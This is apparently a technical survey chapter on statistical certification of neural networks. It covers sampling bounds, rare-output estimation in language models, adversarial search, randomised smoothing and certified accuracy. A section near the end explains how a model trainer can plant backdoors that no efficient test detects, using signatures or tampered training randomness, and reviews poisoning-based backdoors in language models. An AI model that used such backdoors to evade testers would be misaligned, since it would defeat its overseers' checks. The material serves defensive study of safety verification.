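A tester who finds no violation of f ≤ t in enough samples can conclude, with confidence 1−δ, that f stays below t + m on the whole box. If the tester also knows that any violation would reach t + m somewhere, they can conclude with the same confidence that f ≤ t everywhere on the box.

The toy network has L = 1.5, and its input square has sides of length 2. To show that f stays below 0.1, a tester can set t = 0 and m = 0.1, which gives m/L = 1/15. If f reached 0.1 anywhere, its output would be above 0 on at least 1/900 of the square. If 4,143 random points all gave outputs of 0 or less, the tester could conclude with 99% confidence that f < 0.1 everywhere on the square.

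The number of samples now depends on the dimension. For m/L = 0.1 on the unit box:

| Input dimension d | Lower bound on p if f reaches t + m | Clean random samples for 99% confidence | Grid points for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 44 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 459 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 460,515 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 10^−10 | 46 billion | 9.8 million |
| 784 | 10^−784 | about 5 × 10^784 | about 10^548 |

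The last column is for a regular grid with five points per axis. Every input is within 0.1 of a grid point in each coordinate, so if f ≤ t at all grid points, f ≤ t + m everywhere, with no error probability. With five input dimensions, the grid needs about 150 times fewer evaluations than random sampling. Random sampling is better than a grid for estimating p, but not when the claim has to cover every input.

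No black-box method can improve on the grid in the worst case. Suppose every evaluation returns t. Each evaluation rules out an output above t + m only within 0.1 of the tested point, which is a cube of volume 0.2^d. Fewer than 5^d such cubes can't cover the box, so the output could still exceed t + m at an uncovered point. This holds even if the tester chooses each input after seeing the previous outputs.

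Many functions are easier than this worst case, because an output far below t rules out a violation in a larger cube. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, calculate how much this helps when the task is to find the maximum of f and certify it to within m. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of evaluations is proportional to the integral of

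1/(max f − f(x) + m)^d

over the region. Inputs with outputs far below the maximum add little to this integral. A constant function is the hardest case, even though every input attains its maximum, because a hidden bump could be anywhere.

The tester also needs a valid value of L, which can't be determined from a finite number of runs. The tester can compute a simple bound from the weights by adding up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, taking the largest sum in each layer, and multiplying these together. For the toy network this gives 2 × 2.5 = 5, more than three times the true value of 1.5, and raises the number of samples from 4,143 to about 46,000. With 784 inputs, overestimating L by the same factor would multiply the number of samples by about 10^410.

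A low input dimension also doesn't guarantee a small number of samples, because L can grow exponentially with depth. The zigzag function built with 30 hidden layers has slopes of 2^30, and a spike of height 1 with sides that steep would be about two billionths wide. Exact verification of deep networks is also hard with a single input, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that it remains hard with at most four neurons per layer.

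## How small a failure probability can sampling certify?

A tester can bound p without knowing how fast the output can change. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when p is small. After a million tests without a violation, it gives an upper bound of about 0.0012 with 95% confidence. An exact calculation from the same data gives 0.000003, 400 times smaller.

### Tests without a failure

If the violation probability is p, then n independent tests are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, and it equals δ when

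p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

A network with a larger p would pass all n tests with probability below δ. A tester who reports this value as an upper bound after n clean tests is therefore wrong with probability at most δ. The bound is at most ln(1/δ)/n and is very close to that for large n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The table shows how many clean tests each bound needs. The last column gives the average number of failures per billion queries if p equals the bound.

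| Bound on p | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | Confidence 1 − 10^−12 | Failures per billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 299 | 459 | 2,750 | 10 million |
| 10^−3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 27,618 | 1 million |
| 10^−4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 276,297 | 100,000 |
| 10^−5 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 2.8 million | 10,000 |
| 10^−6 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 28 million | 1,000 |
| 10^−7 | 30 million | 46 million | 276 million | 100 |
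| 10^−8 | 300 million | 461 million | 2.8 billion | 10 |
| 10^−9 | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 28 billion | 1 |

The number of tests grows slowly with the confidence required, as it did with Hoeffding's inequality. Going from 95% confidence to 1 − 10^−12 takes about 9 times as many tests, whereas making the bound on the failure probability a million times smaller takes a million times as many. A δ of 10^−12 means little in practice, because a bug in the judge or a flaw in the sampling is far more likely than that.

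After a million tests without a failure, p could still be as high as 3·10^−6 at 95% confidence. People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). At one billion queries a day, that bound would mean up to 3,000 failures a day. To show with 95% confidence that N uses will produce at most one failure on average, a tester needs about 3N tests without a failure.

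The network's failure probability must also be well below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing. Certifying p ≤ 10^−6 at 95% confidence takes 3.0 million tests without a failure. A network with p = 5·10^−7 meets the requirement but passes them all only 22% of the time. A network with p = 10^−7 passes 74% of the time.

### When some tests fail

Clopper and Pearson published the general solution in 1934. If k of the n tests fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

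Σ C(n, i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(n−i) = δ, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. For k = 0 the sum has one term, (1 − p)^n, and the solution is the zero-failure bound. The bound falls below the true p only if the tester happens to see so few failures that a count that low has probability below δ, and that happens with probability at most δ. The argument holds for every n and every p. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution doesn't have this property. With no failures its width is zero, so it would "certify" p = 0 after ten tests.

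At 95% confidence and for large n, the upper bound on p is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two, 10.5/n after five and 17/n after ten. In a two-sided interval, the upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and the lower end is the value at which k or more would have that probability. Ten failures in 10,000 tests give a 95% interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018, so the upper end is almost four times the lower.

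Nazeri and colleagues apply the two-sided interval to language models and note that its lower end stays at zero until the first failure. In their example, a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at one randomness setting and four at a higher setting, and the interval jumped each time a harmful answer appeared.

After a failure, a developer usually wants to repair the network. The repaired network has its own failure probability p, so clean tests from before the repair don't count towards a bound on it.

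### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers who build flight-control software encountered this limit decades ago. Life-critical systems have traditionally had to keep their failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for missions of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to demonstrate this by testing. A system that fails with probability 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission runs for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure. A test would have to run three times as long without a failure to establish that probability with 95% confidence.

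Butler and Finelli also examined *reliability growth models*, which use the history of repairs to predict how reliable the latest version is. In one earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after one repair to 0.00077 after six. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure probabilities and extended it. At ten inputs per second, the flight requirement corresponds to 2.78·10^−15 per input, and the line reaches that value after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

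Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Two separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 runs would fail together once in 10 billion runs if their failures were independent. But programmers may make the same mistakes, and testing independence directly would require measuring how often both programs fail at once, which is the probability that was too small to measure.

These times depend on test speed. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a month and a test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected test time drops to 16 days. Developers can also test many copies of a neural network in parallel and faster than real time. The large image classifiers that Baluta and colleagues tested took an average of 3 milliseconds per sample. At that speed, one graphics processor can run 3.0 billion tests in about 104 days. A bound of 10^−9 per input is therefore feasible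 for such a classifier, if a program can judge the outputs. Testing to the flight requirement of 2.78·10^−15 would still take about 100,000 years at the same speed. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

### The Bayesian version

In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar case with Bayesian statistics, which treats p itself as uncertain and starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over its possible values. Suppose that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand. After n clean tests, the probability that p exceeds b is

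(1 − b)^(n+1).

The 95% bound is almost the same as before, as if the tester had run one more test. But it now means that there is a 95% chance that this particular network meets the bound, given the prior. The same calculation gives the probability that the next N uses are all free of failures:

(n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

After a million tests without a failure, the chance that the next million also pass is about one half. The chance that the next billion, or one day of use in the earlier example, all pass is 0.1%.

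Clean tests alone never show that p is zero, since the bound 1 − δ^(1/n) is positive for every finite n. A Bayesian tester can conclude that p = 0, but that conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Suppose the prior gives p = 0 a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly between 0 and 1. A million clean tests then raise the probability that p = 0 from 1% to 99.99%. If the prior instead puts the other 99% on p = 10^−9, the same tests raise it only to 1.001%.

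### Sampling where the failures are

The example of two networks that differ only on a small set showed that a tester who draws inputs from D and doesn't know the weights needs roughly 1/p samples. Methods that estimate smaller probabilities need extra information or an extra assumption.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution Q that produces violations more often than D does, and corrects for the change by weighting each violation. A violation at input x counts as D(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of x under the two distributions. If Q can produce every violating input, the average of these weights over all draws is an *unbiased* estimate of p, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions.

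In the toy network, the specification "f ≤ −0.001" fails with probability 0.00033 under the uniform distribution. All violations have x1 above 0.99, so let Q be uniform on that strip, which is 1/200 of the square. One draw in 15 from Q is a violation, and each violation has weight 1/200. A thousand draws from Q give about 67 violations and an estimate of 67/1,000 × 1/200 ≈ 0.00033. A thousand draws from the whole square would most likely contain none.

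Here the tester can get a guarantee by dividing the Clopper–Pearson interval for 67 violations in 1,000 draws by 200, which gives a range of about 0.00026 to 0.00042. But this relies on the geometric proof that no violation lies outside the strip. If the network also contained the narrow bump around (0.3, 0), no draw from Q could find it. The tester could take half of the n draws from D as a safeguard, but if those contain no violations, they bound the probability of violations elsewhere only by about 6/n. Importance sampling therefore gives a better certificate than the zero-failure bound only where the tester has some other reason to know where the violations are.

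### The first tests on language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) began this line of work on language models. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. A language model gives every token a score, called a *logit*, and they always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so the only randomness was in the input. They defined eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words, and drew the variable tokens independently. The task was to estimate how often the model would output a target token.

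To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could run the model only 2^16 times (65,536). Ordinary sampling would almost always produce no occurrences of the target. Zero occurrences would give a guaranteed 95% upper bound of 4.6·10^−5, which is correct for all these tokens but doesn't distinguish a probability of 10^−5 from one of 10^−9.

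Two of their methods are forms of importance sampling. One uses gradients to identify the tokens that raise the target's logit and samples those more often, still choosing each position independently. The other is a random walk over whole inputs that favours those with a high target logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

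The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, studies the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits, and extrapolates from ordinary inputs to rare ones without looking for inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the final list of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples, then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other input. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Suppose the target appears only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 30,000 inputs. The 65,536 samples probably contain both unusual values, but on different inputs. Recombining the parts gives an estimate of about 10^−9.

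That estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be. If the unusual values always occur together, the true probability is one in 30,000, and if they never do, it is zero. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying the failure rates of separate programs applies here too, since checking independence for values this rare would take as many samples as measuring the probability directly.

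In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both importance-sampling methods beat activation extrapolation, and all of these methods beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because searching for inputs that produce a given output can be infeasible. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability. None of these methods gives a guaranteed bound, and the estimates were scored only for single tokens, whereas a harmful answer usually consists of many.

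### Reaching a rare event in steps

*Multilevel splitting* estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. In the toy network, a random input gives an output above −0.1 with probability 3.6%. Among the inputs that do, 9.4% give an output above −0.01, and among these, 9.9% give one above −0.001. The product, 0.00033, is the probability of an output above −0.001. A few hundred samples are enough for a rough estimate of each factor. To get samples for the next step, the method keeps the inputs whose outputs are above the current level, copies them, and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes the output below the level. Webb used this method on image classifiers.

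The idealised version is unbiased, but in practice the copies have to move far enough to represent the whole region above the level. The method also works only if higher scores lead towards the violations, so it would probably miss the narrow bump.

Tokens are discrete, which makes small random moves difficult, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the activations. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and the rare event is a score of at least zero. Parulekar and Liu fit a probability distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, and the copies move according to it. The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of that distribution's tails. They chose a Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. In their tuning runs, normal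 tails gave a median loss about five times higher.

They tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions, and also changed how to score the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Wu and Hilton's loss is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

Overestimating by a factor of 10 costs 1.4 and underestimating by the same factor costs 6.7, which suits a safety test. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, as it often was for importance sampling on the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula that they fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real test. Parulekar and Liu instead use

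∫ (t − p)·(t + s)^(−α) dt, taken from p to p̂,

and weight each token so that rare and less rare ones count about equally. The small constant s keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. This is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting its honest estimate. With s = 0 and α = 2 it is Wu and Hilton's loss.

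At α = 1.5, which treats both kinds of error about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. At α = 2, activation extrapolation scored better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. The ranking therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a risk than to raise a false alarm.

The reference values are uncertain too. A token with probability 10^−9 should appear about four times in 2^32 inputs, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for four occurrences runs from 2.5·10^−10 to 2.4·10^−9. The methods' own errors were larger, with standard deviations across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu state that their method estimates risk and does not certify safety. It relies on assumed tails, and they also warn that an extreme activation it finds may not correspond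 to any actual text.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

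To estimate these rates with fewer samples, they use importance sampling. They sample from a distribution Q, a less safe copy of the model made by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They compute the vector from the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless examples. Mixing in the original model, or switching back to it after the first few tokens, keeps Q close enough to the original for the importance weights to stay manageable. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

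This check covers only failures common enough to appear in 10,000 samples. Even 10,000 answers without a failure would only show that p is below 3·10^−4, and some of the reported estimates are far smaller, including 5·10^−12 for one request to the model Phi-4. The method is unbiased, but if Q hardly ever produces some kind of harmful answer that the original model gives, most runs will miss it and underestimate p. The estimate for one request to another model, Qwen2.5-7B, was exactly zero, although a reworded version of the same request gave 0.14.

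Nazeri and colleagues get a guaranteed lower bound on p in a different way, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct harmful answers that a search has found. A language model assigns an exact probability to every answer, so the bound holds with certainty, with no δ, provided that the judge labelled those answers correctly. The search can use any heuristic without affecting the guarantee. But a lower bound can only show that a model is unsafe, because harmful answers that the search missed may add an unknown amount to p.

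### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from the worst of many queries when the developer can test only a few of them. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no test query triggers the behaviour, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the forecast extrapolates from the highest ones.

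The method assumes that −ln(−ln p), where p is now the elicitation probability, has a tail like that of the *Gumbel distribution*, one of three families that describe the largest of many random values under fairly general conditions. The logarithm of the worst query's probability then shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the method forecasts an exponent of about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore succeed 1.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

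For their main experiments, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which the model can compute in a single pass. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

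The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten values is sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and that a small test set may not reach the extreme tail. If one query in a million triggers the behaviour through a mechanism that the others don't share, the ten highest values contain no information about it.

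Angell and colleagues made similar predictions from their own estimates, using 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. Predictions from 30% of the rewordings closely matched the results on the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same requests, which is an easier test than predicting responses to new requests.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 500,000 queries, and they expect the same linear trend to hold for much larger deployments. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion would require extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested.

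## Does a sampling guarantee hold against an adversary or on new inputs?

A bound on p applies to inputs from D, the distribution that the tester sampled. After deployment, inputs come from some other distribution Q, and a small p limits the failure rate there only if Q resembles D. The simplest condition is a *density-ratio bound*, a number M such that no set of inputs is more than M times as likely under Q as under D. The violating inputs have probability p under D, so the failure rate under Q is at most M·p.

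In the toy network, "f ≤ −0.1" fails with probability 8/225, or 3.6%, when D is uniform on the square. If Q is uniform on the right half, M is 2 and the failure rate is at most 7.1%. Every violation lies in the right half, so this is the exact rate, and M and p alone can't give a better bound. If Q is uniform on the strip x1 > 14/15, M is 30 and M·p is above 1, so the bound is useless, and every input from Q violates the specification. If Q produces only inputs with x1 = 1, no M exists, because D gives that edge probability zero. The specification "f < 0" then fails on every input from Q, even though its failure probability under D is p = 0.

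The same factor M applies to a certificate from samples. If n tests all pass, the rule of three bounds the failure rate under Q by about 3M/n with 95% confidence. Keeping the original bound of about 3/n takes M times as many tests.

### When the inputs drift

Inputs can change without an attacker, as a car's camera images do when winter comes. M is then hard to determine, because it depends on every set of inputs, including sets too rare to appear in any sample. It can also be enormous even when the distribution of each coordinate hardly changes. If the 784 pixels of an image were independent and one value of each became 10% more likely, M would be 1.1 to the power 784, or about 3·10^32. The real failure rate might barely change, but the bound must cover the case where every change makes violations more likely.

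Drift can also bring inputs that D never produced. Suppose that 1% of the new inputs are of this kind and the rest come from D. No M exists, but the failure rate is at most 0.99·p + 0.01. If a tester had certified at most 3 failures per million, the bound is about 10,003 per million, and making p smaller would hardly improve it.

The direct remedy is to collect inputs from Q and test again. This works only after the change has happened, and it fails if the model behaves differently when tested.

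### Attackers who retry and attackers who search

Wu and Hilton warn that rare bad inputs can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially when an adversary chooses the shift. The size of the increase depends on how the adversary searches for these inputs.

The weakest attacker draws inputs from D, like the tester, and keeps trying. The chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

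1 − (1 − p)^k.

After a million clean tests, the 95% bound on p is 3·10^−6. If p equals that bound, an attacker who makes 100,000 tries has a 26% chance of at least one success. In general, substituting the zero-failure bound for p gives an attacker who makes k tries after n clean tests a chance of at most 1 − δ^(k/n). An attacker who makes as many tries as the tester could therefore succeed with probability up to 1 − δ, or 95% here. Holding the attacker to a 1% chance takes about 300 clean tests per try, or 30 million for 100,000 tries. A model's provider can also limit k by restricting how often each user may query the model, though an attacker with many accounts can get around that.

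A stronger attacker uses each output to choose the next input. In the toy square, a random point violates the specification "f ≤ −0.001" about once in 3,000 draws. The attacker starts at a random point and keeps moving in the direction in which f rises fastest, without leaving the square. From the right-hand triangle, the attacker goes straight to the edge x1 = 1, where f = 0 violates the specification. From the top and bottom triangles, the attacker reaches a horizontal edge and follows it to a corner with x1 = 1. Only from the left-hand triangle does the attacker get stuck, at x1 = −1, where f = −1.

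The attack therefore succeeds from three quarters of all starting points. It works equally well against "f < 0", for which p is zero. An attacker who can't see the weights can estimate the slope by changing one coordinate at a time, which takes d + 1 runs per step, or three here. Success depends on whether the outputs lead towards a violation, and p gives almost no information about that. The same search would rarely find the narrow bump at (0.3, 0).

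Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks, note that adversarial perturbations take fairly little computation to find, but that random noise is seldom adversarial unless it is large. To see why, suppose a linear classifier takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so the input has d = 150,528 coordinates, and its decision boundary is a Euclidean distance of 1 from the photograph. (The Euclidean length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.) An attacker who knows the weights can move straight towards the boundary and cross it with a perturbation only slightly longer than 1.

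Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 in every coordinate has a total length of about 97, almost a hundred times that of the attack. But its component toward the boundary is typically only 0.25. To cross the boundary, that component must reach four standard deviations, which happens in about 3 of 100,000 draws.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In these examples the weakness is an accident of training, but whoever trains the network can also plant one deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

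One of their constructions works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The network behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ, whether they search randomly or cleverly. A sampling test on the backdoored network gives a correct result because inputs with a valid signature have almost no probability under D, but the key holder can produce such inputs at will.

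That construction assumes a tester who can only run the network. For two simple kinds of network, one with a single layer of ReLUs, Goldwasser and colleagues also build backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

They infer that such backdoors would limit fast verifiers. Suppose a training method always returned perfectly robust classifiers, and someone could plant such a backdoor in them. Every input to the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example nearby, yet no efficient algorithm could distinguish that classifier from an honest one. A fast, sound verifier could then almost never prove the honest classifiers robust, because it could not prove the same of the backdoored ones, and its proofs would therefore distinguish the two.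 An exact verifier with exponential time could still prove the honest classifiers robust.

The answer depends on how the attacker gets access. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of the training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network the secret rule that activates the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn is therefore also too hard to install this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples that activate the backdoor, which random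 tests from D would hardly ever supply. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who choose the weights or the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to every input before the network processes it, which could destroy a signature without anyone having to find it. The defense works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows the noise level in advance can design the backdoor to survive it.

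### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also produce a guarantee that covers every small perturbation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and returns the label that f gives most often. Let A be that label and p_A its probability under the noise. Then g returns A for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

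σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof compares two distributions, as the density-ratio bound does. Fix a perturbation v of length |v|. The noisy copies of x follow a Gaussian centred at x, which plays the part of D, and the noisy copies of x + v follow the same Gaussian centred at x + v, which plays the part of Q. The ratio of their densities at a point z is

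exp(v·(z − x)/σ² − |v|²/(2σ²)).

This has no upper limit, so no M exists. But it depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v, and it is large only when that distance is large, which is rare for samples from D.

All the tester knows about f is that labels other than A have probability at most 1 − p_A around x. To gain as much as possible from the shift, those labels would have to occupy the points with the highest ratio, which are all the points beyond a flat boundary at right angles to v. That boundary lies at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre to x + v brings it closer by |v|, so the probability of A is still at least

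Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |v|/σ).

If |v| < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), this is above 1/2 and A remains the most frequent label. The condition does not depend on the dimension because only the component of the noise along v matters.

The worst case in the proof is a linear classifier. In the example with the boundary at distance 1, σ = 0.25 gives p_A = Φ(4), so the formula returns 0.25 × 4 = 1, the true distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from p_A alone.

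The earlier method of extending a result from samples to all inputs needed a valid Lipschitz constant for the network. With smoothing, the function Φ⁻¹(probability of A) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in Euclidean distance, whatever the base network f is. The theorem therefore holds even if f contains a backdoor, as long as the trigger's Euclidean norm is smaller than the certified radius.

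Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has three steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and compute a lower Clopper–Pearson bound on the candidate's probability.
3. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

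If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound at δ = 0.001 is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. If 1% of them disagree, the radius falls to about 2.29σ. Even with perfect agreement, it grows very slowly with the number of samples:

| Certified radius | Unanimous samples needed at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |
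| 6σ | 7 billion |

(Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000 for 4σ, which is about half of what their formula requires.)

The certificate is a worst-case claim about every perturbation within the radius, and δ bounds the chance that the noise samples were misleading. It applies to the smoothed classifier g, while the base classifier f may still have adversarial examples right next to x. Because g follows the majority of f's predictions under noise, the classifier with fewer violations around x is the better base of the two that Baluta and colleagues sketch, even though its nearest violation is closer.

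Whoever deploys g also has to sample for every prediction. On ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 noisy copies, and g abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker may be able to cause more abstentions by moving the image close to the edge of the certified radius.

### Where the dimension returns

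The image specifications in the verification competition let every pixel change by up to r. If all d coordinates change by r, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of r·√d, so a smoothing certificate covers the whole box only if its radius is at least that large. The largest r it covers is therefore its radius divided by √d. For the photographs above, √d is 388. With σ = 0.5 and perfect agreement, the Euclidean radius is 1.9, which allows each colour value to change by 0.0049 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.25 of the 255 brightness steps. Researchers often study attacks of 8 or 16 steps. Certifying 8 steps this way would take noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

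Other kinds of noise don't avoid the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider every noise distribution that would give such a guarantee for all base classifiers. The noise around x and around x + v must look nearly the same for every allowed perturbation v, even one that changes all the coordinates at once. They prove that the variance must therefore grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the coordinates, and that dividing the Gaussian radius by √d is almost the best possible method. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about Gaussian noise. In October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still describes dividing by √d as a way to get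 state-of-the-art certificates for ℓ∞ perturbations.

How harmful this is depends on the images. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. Enlarging a picture from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels replaces each pixel with 16, and averaging each block of 16 reduces the noise by a factor of four. The noise that Blum and colleagues require also grows by a factor of four, so the two effects cancel for an enlarged copy of the same picture. The problem arises when the extra pixels carry detail that averaging would erase.

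A tester can also sample from a second noise distribution instead of relying on p_A alone. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), this can certify a Euclidean radius that grows like √d, which would cancel the division by √d. The radius can't grow this way for every network, because for a linear classifier the radius computed from p_A alone is already the true distance to the boundary.

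### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare these methods by *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with at least a given certified radius. Most of the progress on smoothing since 2019 has come from better base classifiers. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) remove most of the noise with an image-generating model of 552 million parameters, then classify the result with a second network, which they train on the cases where the noise removal works worst.

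The main alternative needs no samples. Brau and colleagues describe networks built so that the output scores never change by more than the input does, both measured by Euclidean length. If the highest score leads the next one by a margin m, no perturbation shorter than m/√2 can change the label. A single run gives this certificate, with no failure probability δ. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to 2 billion parameters with matrices that preserve the length of every input.

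The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. A perturbation of length 1 could change one colour value by its full range, or 1,000 of them by 8 brightness steps each.

| Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | Hu and colleagues, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | – | – | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | – |
| 1 | 37% | 64% | 22.4% |
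| 2 | 19% | 40% | – |
| 3 | 12% | 29% | – |

Smoothing is well ahead at radius 1, and the smoothed classifier also has higher ordinary accuracy, at 79% compared with 41% for the network that Hu and colleagues trained for that radius. But smoothing takes far more computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

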